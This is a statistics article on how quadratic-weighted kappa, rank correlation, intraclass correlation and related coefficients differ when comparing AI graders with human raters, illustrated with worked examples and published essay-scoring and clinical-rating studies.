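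For Rater 1 and the AI, the sample variances and the covariance are all 1.167, and the corrected formula gives 0.68 as before. Leaving out the factor would give 0.70. The error disappears when the raters have equal means and becomes negligible with hundreds of items. With ten or fifteen items it can change the second decimal, which may explain why two programs give slightly different kappas for the same ratings.

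### The link to the intraclass correlation

Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that QWK can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation when the number of items is large. Tinsley and Weiss computed an intraclass correlation to estimate the reliability of their three judges. According to Warrens, quadratic weights became the usual choice for ordinal scales because of Fleiss and Cohen's result.

Among the versions of the intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1) counts a severity difference as error, while ICC(3,1) ignores it. For two raters, ICC(3,1) is

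$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{2 s_{12}}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

This is Schuster's formula without the severity term. For Rater 1 and the AI, ICC(3,1) is 1, ICC(2,1) is 0.70 and QWK is 0.68. With many items, the two intraclass correlations are equal only if the raters are equally severe on average, although Warrens writes that having many items is enough. With a hundred copies of the ten answers, ICC(2,1) would fall to 0.68, the same as QWK, while ICC(3,1) would still be 1. *Quadratically Weighted Agreement Coefficients* also links QWK to ICC(2,1), which counts severity, and finds that ICC(3,1), which doesn't, equals QWK only when the raters' means are equal. A paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the version may therefore be reporting a value close to QWK or one that can't detect a lenient AI.

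In a real example from De Raadt and colleagues, two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items, using a scale from 1 to 4. They disagreed on 23% of the items, always by one category, and the first observer was always more generous. Pearson's correlation was 0.83, ICC(3,1) was 0.81 and QWK was 0.77. The drop from 0.83 to 0.81 comes from the difference in spread between the observers' ratings, and the drop from 0.81 to 0.77 comes from the difference in severity. When the association is positive, Pearson's correlation is never lower than ICC(3,1), and ICC(3,1) is never lower than QWK.

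Warrens proves that QWK, ICC(3,1) and Pearson's correlation are all weighted kappas. Subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores before squaring the distances gives ICC(3,1). Dividing by each rater's standard deviation as well gives Pearson's correlation. QWK uses the raw scores, so it penalises differences in both severity and spread.

Like other reliability estimates, QWK depends on how much the items differ. Among the five weakest answers in the example, the humans' mean squared difference is 0.4, the same as in the full set. But the chance level is only 0.48 for these answers, so QWK drops from 0.81 to 0.17.

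### The link to Lin's concordance coefficient

Researchers who compare measuring instruments independently arrived at the QWK formula derived above. In *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed an index of how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin. Penn State's statistics course page *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* defines this index as twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference in means.

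Lin's picture shows what QWK measures. Each answer is a point, with Rater 1's score on the horizontal axis and the AI's on the vertical axis. Points on the 45-degree line represent equal scores. The ten answers fall exactly on a straight line, so Pearson's correlation is 1. But that line runs one unit above the 45-degree line, which lowers Lin's coefficient to 0.68.

Because Lin's coefficient doesn't need categories, the same calculation works for scores such as 3.5, the average of a 3 and a 4 from two human markers. Readers can also use it to recover statistics that a study left out, so *Quadratically Weighted Agreement Coefficients* recommends that researchers publish every rater's mean and variance. The two neurologists had means of 2.81 and 2.52 and variances of 0.99 and 1.09. Together with their QWK of 0.63, these figures imply a covariance of about 0.68 and a Pearson correlation of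 about 0.65. Because QWK is only slightly below the correlation, differences in the neurologists' severity and spread lowered it little, and most of the shortfall from 1 came from disagreement about individual patients.

### The assumption of equal steps

QWK weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the category numbers, so a 1 against a 2 counts the same as a 3 against a 4, and a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as either. De Raadt and colleagues point out that this uses more information than the order of the categories.

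Suppose 4 is the pass mark in the ten-item example, so the step from 3 to 4 matters more than the others. If that step counts double, the five scores become 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The humans' QWK then falls from 0.81 to 0.72, because two of their four disagreements are between a 3 and a 4. QWK between Rater 1 and the AI falls only from 0.68 to 0.67. If the step counts five times as much as the others, Rater 1 agrees slightly better with the AI (0.58) than with Rater 2 (0.57). Few examiners would give the step that much weight, but the grades are the same throughout, and rho is still 0.84 for the humans and 1 for Rater 1 and the AI.

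Some methodologists reject weighted kappa because the weights are a matter of judgment. De Raadt and colleagues report that Tinsley and Weiss (2000) advised against both linear and quadratic weights, and that other critics would avoid weights unless a well-established theory supports them. Warrens finds it "somewhat peculiar" that quadratic weights became standard based only on the intraclass argument, since the intraclass and Pearson correlations fit that argument exactly, even in small samples. Warrens suggests that researchers with ordinal ratings could replace weighted kappa with, for example, Spearman's rho.

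That would remove the arbitrary weights, but also any penalty for the AI's extra point. Researchers may want to show that an AI gives the same marks as a human, but doubt that the steps between categories are equal. They can replace the category numbers with values they can justify, as in the pass-mark example, and report whether the conclusion changes.

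## Why raters can agree on order and disagree on scores

Rater 1 and the AI have a rho of 1 and a QWK of 0.68, so they rank the answers in the same order but give them different scores. Neither number shows how the scores differ. An AI that is too lenient can have the same QWK as one that gives almost every answer a middling score, but the two need different corrections. Rearranging the QWK formula separates these two problems.

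### One correlation and two penalties

Let r be Pearson's correlation between the raw scores, s₁ and s₂ the raters' standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ their means, with n as the divisor throughout. The covariance in the numerator of QWK equals r × s₁ × s₂, so

$$\text{QWK} = r \times \frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2} \times \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

The second factor penalizes unequal spread. It is 1 if the raters have the same standard deviation and shrinks as their standard deviations move apart. The third factor penalizes unequal severity and is 1 if the means are equal. Both penalties can be calculated from the marginal distributions alone, so only r depends on which answer got which score.

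| Pair | Rho | r | Spread penalty | Severity penalty | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and Rater 2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Rater 1 and AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rater 2 and AI | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Rater 1 and the AI that gives only 3s and 4s | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The two humans used each score equally often, so neither penalty applies to them and their QWK equals r. Both penalties apply to the AI that gives only 3s and 4s. Like the first AI, it averages one point more than the humans, but its severity penalty is harsher (0.57 instead of 0.68). Its narrow range makes the variances in the formula smaller, so the same gap between the means lowers QWK more.

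Statisticians use the same split for continuous measurements. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, expresses Lin's concordance coefficient as Pearson's correlation, r, times a "bias correction factor", the product of the two penalties above. The review describes r as a measure of precision and the correction factor as a measure of accuracy. Multiplying r by the spread penalty alone gives ICC(3,1).

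Neither penalty can exceed 1, which is why QWK is never higher than a positive r. (When r is negative, the penalties pull QWK up towards zero, and QWK is the higher of the two.)

The next table gives QWK for a human and an AI whose scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.8. The gap between their means is in units of the human's standard deviation (SD).

| AI's SD as a share of the human's | Equal means | 0.25 SD apart | 0.5 SD apart | 1 SD apart |
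|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Small differences in spread or leniency lower quadratic-weighted kappa only slightly. Kappa falls by 0.02 if the AI's scores have four fifths of the human's spread, and by about the same amount if the AI is a quarter of a standard deviation more lenient. Larger differences lower it far more. None of these differences affects rho, so the same rho is compatible with every cell of the table.

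### Severity, and a reversed comparison

If two raters differ only in severity, subtracting a constant from one rater's scores removes the difference. In the ten-item example, subtracting one point from each of the AI's scores makes them identical to Rater 1's. Exact agreement with Rater 1 rises from none of the ten answers to all ten, and QWK from 0.68 to 1. QWK with Rater 2 rises from 0.55 to 0.81, the same as between the two humans, while rho doesn't change.

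Before that correction, the two statistics give opposite answers when the humans serve as the baseline for the AI:

| | Rho | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two humans | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Between the AI and a human, on average | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| The same, after subtracting one point from the AI | 0.92 | 0.90 |

By rho, the AI agrees with the humans better than they agree with each other. By QWK, it does much worse.

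Less than a full point of leniency is enough to cause the reversal. If the AI scored every answer a fixed amount above Rater 1, with fractions allowed, its average QWK with the humans would drop below their 0.81 once that amount passed about half a point, which is about half a standard deviation of the human scores.

In Sunkavalli's audit of AI essay graders, a change in severity moved QWK and the correlation in opposite directions. The average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. The correlation with the human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, while QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25. A school choosing between the two versions by correlation would have slightly favored 4.6, while QWK would have more strongly favored 4.5.

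Sunkavalli also tried subtracting each model's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores. This reduced the root-mean-square error on other essays from 191 points to 160, averaged over the models. Rescaling the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. Most of the error therefore came from disagreement about individual essays rather than differences in severity or spread, as expected with correlations of around 0.5.

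The correction still made a large difference at a pass mark of 600. Under Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, 56% of all essays failed despite a passing human score. The correction reduced this share to 10%, but it raised the share that passed despite a failing human score from 1% to 16%.

Subtraction also fails when a lenient rater reaches the top of the scale. If the AI in the ten-item example scored two points above Rater 1 wherever the scale allowed, Rater 1's 3s and 4s would all become 5s, which would reduce the spread of the AI's scores. Subtracting two points would then give a QWK of 0.88 with Rater 1 instead of 1, because the AI's scores would no longer distinguish the 3s from the 4s.

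### Compression

Suppose one rater scores ten answers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and another scores them 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4. Both have a mean of 3, so neither is more severe. The second rater avoids the ends of the scale, which is called compression or central tendency. Rho and r are both 0.95. They are below 1 only because the second rater gives the same score to answers the first rater scored 1 and 2, and to those the first rater scored 4 and 5. The standard deviations are 1.41 and 0.89, which makes the spread penalty 0.90 and QWK 0.86.

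A rater who copied the first rater's scores and added 0.8 points to each would also have a QWK of 0.86. Subtracting 0.8 from each of those scores would make them match the first rater's exactly, but no constant shift would help the compressed rater, whose scores are too high at the low end of the scale and too low at the high end.

Stretching the compressed scores so that every 2 becomes a 1 and every 4 becomes a 5 raises QWK to 0.92. Exact agreement stays at six out of ten because the errors only move from the 1s and 5s to the 2s and 4s. QWK still rises because the wider spread of scores increases the disagreement expected by chance, while the observed disagreement stays the same.

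Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found compression in all 18 open-weight language models that scored 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave 97% of their scores as 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for the human raters. The median model's spread was 0.62 times the human spread, which multiplies kappa by 0.90 in the formula above. The models were less consistent in severity, with average scores ranging from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 above. With equal spreads, even the largest of these shifts would also multiply kappa by about 0.90. This supports the paper's argument that a single coefficient can't show how a model errs or whether there is an easy correction.

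The paper's broader conclusion is harder to accept. It holds that calibration limits these models more than their capacity does, but the median model's rank correlation with the human scores was only 0.53, so most of the disagreement was about the order of the essays. Calibrating the best single model also helped little. When Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn new boundaries between the score levels, the model's QWK on the remaining essays fell from 0.575 to 0.538. Even with 400 essays it reached only 0.601. The method that worked combined the average score of the three best models with essay length, and reached a QWK of 0.758. Length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, so including it changed the order of the essays as well as the scale.

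Researchers can also mistake ordinary measurement error for compression. In that study, the models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. Some of that difference would appear without any compression, because an essay with the highest possible score has often been scored a little too high, and a second rater will tend to score it lower. Sunkavalli controlled for this by sorting essays by one trained rater's scores and comparing the AI models with a second trained rater, whose errors are separate. Compression remained clear on two of four essay collections, vanished on the third and reversed on the fourth, where the models' scores were more spread out than the human's. So compression is common in AI raters but depends on the material and the scale. The ratio of standard deviations is a more direct check for it than average scores at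 the extremes.

In medicine, the extreme cases often matter most. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four AI models score clock drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Clock drawing is a quick test for cognitive impairment. The 597 drawings included about 100 at each level. The models tended to score 0s as 1s and 5s as 4s.

GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score on 92% of the drawings, compared with 91% for a smaller model trained on such drawings, so counting one-point errors as agreement hid the problem. GPT-5's average error was larger, at 0.67 points compared with the smaller model's 0.52. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, didn't remove the compression.

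### When QWK is higher than rho

QWK can't exceed a positive Pearson's r, but it can exceed rho. For example, if two raters score five answers 2, 3, 2, 3, 5 and 3, 2, 2, 3, 5, their means and standard deviations are equal, so QWK equals r. Both are 0.83, while rho is 0.56.

The last answer explains the difference. Both raters gave it a 5, two points above the mean, and it accounts for two thirds of each rater's variance. Converting scores to ranks moves it closer to the others, because its rank is only one above the highest rank another answer could have, and its share of the variance falls to 4/9. Without it, the raters' scores for the other four answers are unrelated, and QWK and rho are both 0.

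The further the extreme answer is from the others, the more it raises QWK. If both raters had given it a 4, QWK would be 0.64. If both had given it a 10 on a ten-point scale, QWK would be 0.98. Rho would be 0.56 in both cases. Neither behaviour is wrong in general. If the scores will be used at face value, it is useful to know that both raters recognise an outstanding answer and that their other disagreements are small. But a reader who sees a QWK of 0.98 is unlikely to guess that the raters disagree on the order of the other four answers.

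The gap between rho and QWK therefore also includes the difference between rho and r, which the two penalties don't cover. That difference can hide a penalty. In another of the teacher ratings from de Raadt and colleagues, the two observers have equal means of 2.97 but standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.71. Their r is 0.70, but the spread penalty lowers QWK to 0.50. Rho is 0.56, so comparing rho with QWK would suggest that the observers used the scale in much the same way.

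### How often the choice makes a difference

De Raadt and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether the choice of statistic matters. They compared seven coefficients: unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa, ICC(3,1), Pearson's correlation, rho and tau-b. For each simulated sample, they drew scores for 200 items from two correlated normal distributions, one per rater, and cut the scores into five categories. The correlation before the cut was high (0.8) or medium (0.4), the raters' means were equal or half a standard deviation apart, and their standard deviations were equal or differed by a factor of 1.44. De Raadt and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each of the eight combinations, and counted two coefficients as leading to the same conclusion in a sample if they differed by no more than 0.10.

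| Samples out of 10,000 in which QWK and rho differed by at most 0.10 | High correlation | Medium correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal means, equal variances | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Equal means, unequal variances | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unequal means, equal variances | 8,657 | 9,995 |
| Unequal means, unequal variances | 9,158 | 9,997 |

In real data the two statistics usually agreed as well. When seven pathologists classified 118 cervical tissue samples into five categories, from negative to invasive cancer, QWK and rho were within 0.10 of each other for 15 of the 21 pairs of pathologists. They were that close in 27 of 31 comparisons for classroom observers rating 31 teachers. De Raadt and colleagues concluded that, for their data, it "does not really matter" whether a researcher uses QWK or one of the four correlation coefficients. They recommended Pearson's correlation to anyone who wants to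 take the size of disagreements into account, partly because it has drawn little criticism.

That conclusion depends heavily on how far apart the raters' means were. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal spreads, a gap of half a standard deviation between the means lowers QWK by 0.09, as the table of penalties shows. The hardest simulated condition is therefore just inside the limit of 0.10, which de Raadt and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. With a gap of a full standard deviation, QWK would fall by 0.27, and nearly every sample would exceed that limit. The same gap lowers QWK less when the correlation is medium, which is why the right-hand column looks so reassuring.

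Similar values are also poor evidence that two statistics measure the same thing. In the condition with high correlation, unequal means and equal variances, QWK was within 0.10 of tau-b in all 10,000 samples, but within 0.10 of rho in fewer. Tau-b ignores severity, as rho does, but is usually lower than rho, and QWK's penalty for the difference in severity happened to bring it down to about tau-b's level. When the means were equal, QWK was within 0.10 of tau-b in only 7,636 samples.

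Even in the pathologists' data, the choice of statistic can change which colleague a pathologist agrees with more, because the difference in severity varies from pair to pair. Rho and QWK differ by more than 0.10 for six pairs, all of which include pathologist 4 or pathologist 6, who gave the mildest diagnoses on average. Pathologists 5 and 6, for example, have a rho of 0.58 and a QWK of 0.40, with almost equal spreads but means of 2.65 and 1.76 respectively. Pathologist 4's ratings are closer to pathologist 1's than to pathologist 6's by rho (0.77 compared with 0.70), but closer to pathologist 6's by QWK (0.68 compared with 0.62).

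De Raadt and colleagues also compared the coefficients by how strongly they correlate with each other across samples. Their simulation couldn't reveal this kind of reversal because, within a condition, every sample came from raters with the same underlying difference in severity. A study that compares AI-human pairs with human-human pairs mixes large and small severity differences, so the same rho can occur with very different values of QWK.

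In Sunkavalli's Brazilian essay data, six of the twelve AI models differed from human raters by much more than half a standard deviation. The human scores came from online practice platforms and may not be a very reliable standard, but the gaps were also large where trained raters did the scoring. On one collection of English essays scored from 1 to 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.1 points below two trained raters, who differed from each other by less than 0.05 points.

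The models that Rangel and Davalos tested were closer to the humans. Their largest average shift was just under half a standard deviation of the human scores, which is within the range that de Raadt and colleagues simulated, but the median model compressed its scores by an amount outside the simulated range. Whether rho and QWK lead to the same conclusion therefore depends on the model, prompt and scale, and is immediately clear from the means and standard deviations.

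### Human raters who rank alike but score differently

Experts also use scales differently. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with practising audiologists in consultations with a simulated patient. The AI and a human audiologist each did one consultation for each of 58 cases. Two of four blinded audiologists scored each consultation, which gave 232 ratings.

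Pearson correlations between pairs of raters ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92 on the three parts of the scoring rubric. ICC(2,1), which like QWK counts differences in rater severity as error, was 0.53 to 0.55 on the same parts. For the overall score, the pairwise correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, but ICC(2,1) was 0.57, lower than the lowest pairwise correlation. Some pairs had as few as 16 consultations in common, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but the pattern fits the paper's interpretation that raters agreed more closely on the order of the consultations than on the level of the scores.

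The raters' averages show both problems that the formula separates. The first rater gave the AI's consultations an average of 4.81 out of 5 and the humans' 3.62, while the fourth gave them 3.74 and 2.37. The gap between AI and human was similar for these two raters, but the fourth was more severe, scoring each group more than a point lower. The second rater's averages were 4.01 and 3.37 and the third's were 4.77 and 2.43, so the third put the two groups much further apart. The raters scored different, overlapping sets of consultations, and the third scored only those in Chinese, so not all of these differences reflect how they used the scale.

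The finding that the AI scored higher holds despite these differences between raters. In 115 instances, the same rater scored both the AI's and the human's consultation on a case, and the AI scored higher in 107. A harsh rater is harsh to both, so severity cancels out of the difference. Raters also differ in how widely they spread their scores, which doesn't cancel out, so the size of the AI's lead is less certain than its direction. The lead was 0.64 points by the second rater's scores and 2.34 by the third's.

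## Where quadratic-weighted kappa misleads, and the alternatives proposed

QWK falls when raters differ in severity, in how widely they spread their scores, or in their judgments of individual answers. Besides these rater differences, QWK depends on the items scored, the number of categories on the scale and the weights the analyst chose. Two pairs of raters who disagree equally often and by equal amounts can therefore get very different QWK values.

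### More exact matches, same kappa

Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, starts from a table in which two raters use a three-point scale:

| Rater A ↓ / Rater B → | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 8 | 29 |

The raters never agree on a 2. Warrens then raises only the centre cell, the number of items both raters score 2, to 21 and then to 71.

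| Items | Exact agreement | Kappa | Linear kappa | QWK | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact agreement almost doubles, but QWK doesn't change. Warrens proves that this happens whenever the scale has an odd number of categories and one rater's marginal distribution is symmetric, meaning the rater uses the lowest and highest categories equally often, the second lowest and second highest equally often, and so on. Rater A meets this condition with twelve 1s and twelve 3s, so Rater B's distribution doesn't need to be symmetric.

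This is because a symmetric rater's mean is exactly the middle category. The squared difference expected by chance, summed over all items, then equals the sum of both raters' squared distances from the middle. An item that both raters place in the middle adds nothing to this sum or to the observed squared differences. In all three tables the observed total is 22 and the expected total is 44, so QWK is 1 − 22/44 = 0.50.

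The argument does not require symmetry. If one rater's mean is exactly 4 on a five-point scale, adding any number of items that both raters score 4 leaves QWK unchanged, for the same reason.

The same paper also shows that if one rater's 1s and 3s are spread identically over the other rater's scores, QWK is zero however often the two agree on a 2. Warrens gives one such table with 10% exact agreement and another with 67%.

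Whether this is a defect depends on how QWK is used. QWK behaves sensibly as an estimate of reliability, because the added items are all alike and give the raters nothing to distinguish. The error per item shrinks, but so do the differences between items. QWK fails as a measure of how close two raters' scores are, since it stays the same across the three tables while the mean squared difference drops from 0.76 to 0.22. Rho fails here too, because the added items are all tied with each other and barely change it.

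### When nearly everything gets the same score

Suppose two raters both give a 5 to the same eight of ten answers. The first rater gives the ninth answer a 5 and the second gives it a 4, and these scores are reversed for the tenth. The raters agree exactly on 80% of answers and never differ by more than one point, yet QWK is −0.11 because their mean squared difference, 0.2, is larger than the 0.18 expected by chance.

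Switching to rho doesn't help, because rho is also −0.11. With only two scores in use, ranks carry the same information as the scores, so Pearson's correlation, tau-b and every version of kappa are −0.11 too.

The negative value is correct in a narrow sense, because each rater thought one answer was slightly worse than the rest and they picked different ones. But it depends entirely on those two answers. If the second rater had given the tenth answer a 4 as well, both statistics would rise from below zero, QWK to 0.62 and rho to 0.67, which many researchers would consider satisfactory. This sensitivity to a single score is a good reason to report confidence intervals with both.

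A larger sample of the same kind makes QWK steadier but does not raise it. With 998 matching 5s in place of eight, exact agreement would be 99.8% and QWK would be −0.001. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give a similar example with 1,000 essays. Two raters give the same score to 996 of them, and QWK is 0.49. Both raters give 995 of the essays a 9. Adding more essays that both raters score 9 could not raise QWK above 0.49, because the raters' means are already almost exactly 9 and Warrens's argument applies.

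QWK also depends on where the matches fall on the scale. Doewes and colleagues took a scoring model that matched the human scores on 66% of essays marked from 0 to 3, with a QWK of 0.765. They then moved more of the matches to a score of 1, keeping exact agreement at 66%, and QWK dropped to 0.599. Moving most of those matches to one end of the scale raised it to 0.855. Matches at one end increase the spread of the scores, which increases the disagreement expected by chance.

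Vanbelle and colleagues note that statisticians no longer regard a low kappa with high raw agreement as a paradox, because reliability always depends on the items being rated. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a researcher whose AI judge and human raters both call almost everything excellent, because the data contain very little evidence about whether those raters can recognise a bad answer. Using a different coefficient can't make up for that missing evidence.

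### More categories, usually higher values

Brenner and Kliebsch showed in 1996 that QWK tends to increase with the number of categories. As a simplified example, suppose two raters' impressions of quality are continuous, normally distributed and correlated at 0.8. If both report only "above average" or "below average", QWK is 0.59. If they report on a very fine scale, it approaches 0.80, because rounding discards less of their impressions. Rho also rises, from 0.59 to 0.79, while exact agreement falls from about 80% with two categories towards zero with very many.

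QWK also depends on where the category boundaries are. In the ten-item example, the humans' QWK is 0.81 on the original scale. It falls to 0.38 if their scores are reduced to pass or fail with a pass mark of 4. With a pass mark of 3 it is 1, because both humans scored the same five answers below 3.

This is a practical problem in essay scoring because publishers of essay data sets combine two human scores in different ways. Doewes and colleagues trained models on six sets of school essays, using the higher of the two human scores, their mean or their sum as the target. The sum gave the highest QWK on every set with all three learning algorithms. On one set, a model reached a QWK of 0.68 with the higher score and 0.70 with the sum. The usual minimum for accepting such a model is 0.70, so whether it passed depended on how the same two human scores were combined.

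Some of that gain is real. Doubling all the scores doesn't change QWK, so the sum can only beat the mean because it keeps half points, which the analysts presumably rounded away when they took the mean. A model that predicts the finer scores well captures more information about the essays, but it is a mistake to compare its QWK with one from a coarser scale.

The scale can also affect how raters behave. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). They compared the average human and model scores using an intraclass correlation that, like QWK, counts severity differences as error. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

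The raters must have placed the items differently, because loss of detail can't explain this pattern. Raters could use fractions on every scale, and the middle scale came last. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a model's own scores on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of only 0.74 after rescaling.

The study recommends 0–5, but its evidence for preferring that scale to 0–100 is weak. The difference is 0.013, and the ranking of the scales changes between benchmarks. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5), and 0–100 did best on a test of sentence similarity. Each of these figures comes from 25 items. The safer conclusion is that a concordance measured on one scale doesn't transfer to another, even with the same raters and items.

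### The choice of weights

Linear weights count a gap of two categories twice as heavily as a gap of one, and quadratic weights count it four times as heavily. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* treats these and other schemes as one family, in which the analyst raises the distance to some power. For the two humans in the ten-item example, the choice of power has a large effect:

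| Weight for a gap of d categories | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 1 for any gap (ordinary kappa) | 0.46 |
| Square root of d | 0.55 |
| d (linear) | 0.65 |
| d² (quadratic) | 0.81 |
| d³ | 0.91 |

The humans never differ by more than one point, so the observed disagreement is 0.4 in every row. Only the disagreement expected by chance grows, because shuffled scores include gaps of two and three points. Whenever raters differ by at most one category, quadratic weights give a kappa at least as high as linear weights do.

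When some ratings differ by more than one point, QWK can be higher or lower than linear kappa. In Warrens's table of 100 items, linear kappa is 0.54 and QWK is 0.50. One-point gaps are much rarer than expected by chance (14 items, compared with 34), but two-point gaps are nearly as common as expected (2, compared with 2.4), and QWK gives two-point gaps more weight than linear kappa does.

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for argumentative essays, uses QWK as its main measure but warns that a fixed quadratic penalty may not match what the steps of a marking scheme mean to teachers.

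### Linear weights

Warrens recommends linear weights to anyone who wants a single index of agreement on an ordinal scale. In the three tables above, linear kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.54 as exact agreement increases.

Linear kappa also has a useful interpretation, which Warrens credits to Vanbelle and Albert. It is the weighted average of the ordinary kappas obtained by cutting the scale in two at each possible point, with each cut's expected disagreement as its weight. For the two humans, cutting between 1 and 2 gives a kappa of 0.375, between 2 and 3 gives 1, and between 3 and 4 gives 0.375. The weights are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.32, so the average is 0.65. Linear kappa therefore summarises how well two raters would agree on pass or fail across all possible pass marks.

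Linear kappa is also steadier when the scale changes. When Doewes and colleagues replaced the mean of the human scores with the sum on one set of essays, QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.78 and ordinary kappa fell from 0.53 to 0.35, while linear kappa went from 0.61 to 0.60. On another set, however, linear kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

But linear weights still assume equal steps, and they don't correct for skew. They also penalize severity differences more in the ten-item example, where linear kappa is 0.29 between the AI and each human, compared with 0.65 between the humans. The AI's average QWK with the two humans is 0.61, compared with 0.81 between the humans. The AI's linear kappa is no higher with Rater 1 than with Rater 2, although the AI orders the answers just as Rater 1 does, because its two exact matches with Rater 2 offset two gaps of two points. And because linear kappa is not an intraclass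 correlation, it can't be expressed in terms of means and variances, so a reader can't separate severity from spread as they can with QWK.

Vanbelle and colleagues recommend linear kappa for studies of agreement, because it compares the average distance between two raters' scores with the average distance expected by chance. For studies of reliability they recommend QWK, because only it estimates the share of variance due to the items. In either case, they recommend also reporting the share of items in each category and at least one measure that isn't corrected for chance, such as exact agreement or the mean distance in categories. When three experts read fetal heart recordings, the mean distance between their scores was 0.34 categories and linear kappa was 0.58, which means the mean distance was 42% of that expected by chance.

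Researchers who follow this advice must decide in advance what they want to know, and a study of whether an AI can replace a human marker usually needs the first kind of answer. The second kind requires assumptions that Vanbelle and colleagues themselves call questionable for ordinal data. Interpreting QWK as reliability means assuming that the steps on the scale are equal and that errors are symmetric and equally large everywhere on it. The assumption about errors fails near the ends of the scale, because a rater cannot give a perfect answer too high a score.

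### Gwet's AC2

The most popular remedy for skewed ratings is Kilem Gwet's AC2 coefficient. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) tested QWK on a public collection of essays and on synthetic data, varying data set size, class imbalance and score range. They found that QWK was sometimes unstable or misleading, and recommended variants of AC2 as more reliable across these conditions. *PrivDev* (2026), which maps types of personal data in software to a privacy vocabulary, uses AC2 with quadratic weights alongside raw agreement to judge whether its annotations are reliable enough.

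AC2 has the same form as kappa but a different idea of chance. Let p_a be the weighted agreement, in which a match counts 1 and a gap of d categories on a scale with q categories counts 1 − d²/(q − 1)². Let π_k be the share of all ratings, from both raters together, that fall in category k, and let T be the sum of the weights over all q² cells. Then

$$\text{AC2} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{T}{q(q-1)} \sum_k \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

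When most ratings fall in one category, AC2's chance term p_e shrinks, whereas kappa's grows towards 1 and makes kappa drop sharply. For the ten skewed answers, AC2 has a p_a of 0.988 and a p_e of 0.169, which gives 0.98, compared with −0.11 for kappa.

The raters' AC2 of 0.98 looks much better, but they still haven't agreed on a single weak answer. An AI that gave all ten answers a 5 without reading them would have an AC2 of 0.99 with either rater, higher than the raters have with each other.

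AC2 also depends on how many categories the analyst declares. The value of 0.98 assumes a five-point scale. If a program counts only the scores that occur in the data, 4 and 5, the result is 0.76. The analyst must also choose between linear and quadratic weights, and a published AC2 means little unless both the weights and the number of categories are reported. *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2026), a guide to the R package irrCAC, explains how to specify the weights.

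### Leaving out the correction for chance

A simpler option is to report the raw quadratic-weighted agreement, p_a, alone. Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exposía* for research proposals by computer science students. Two instructors graded each of 55 drafts on 36 criteria, most of them worth one or two points. On average, p_a was 0.79, Krippendorff's alpha 0.20 and Pearson's correlation 0.27. For the students' reviews of each other's work, the three figures were 0.89, 0.13 and 0.18. On several criteria more than 90% of the scores were the same, and Zyska and colleagues consider p_a the most informative measure for those criteria.

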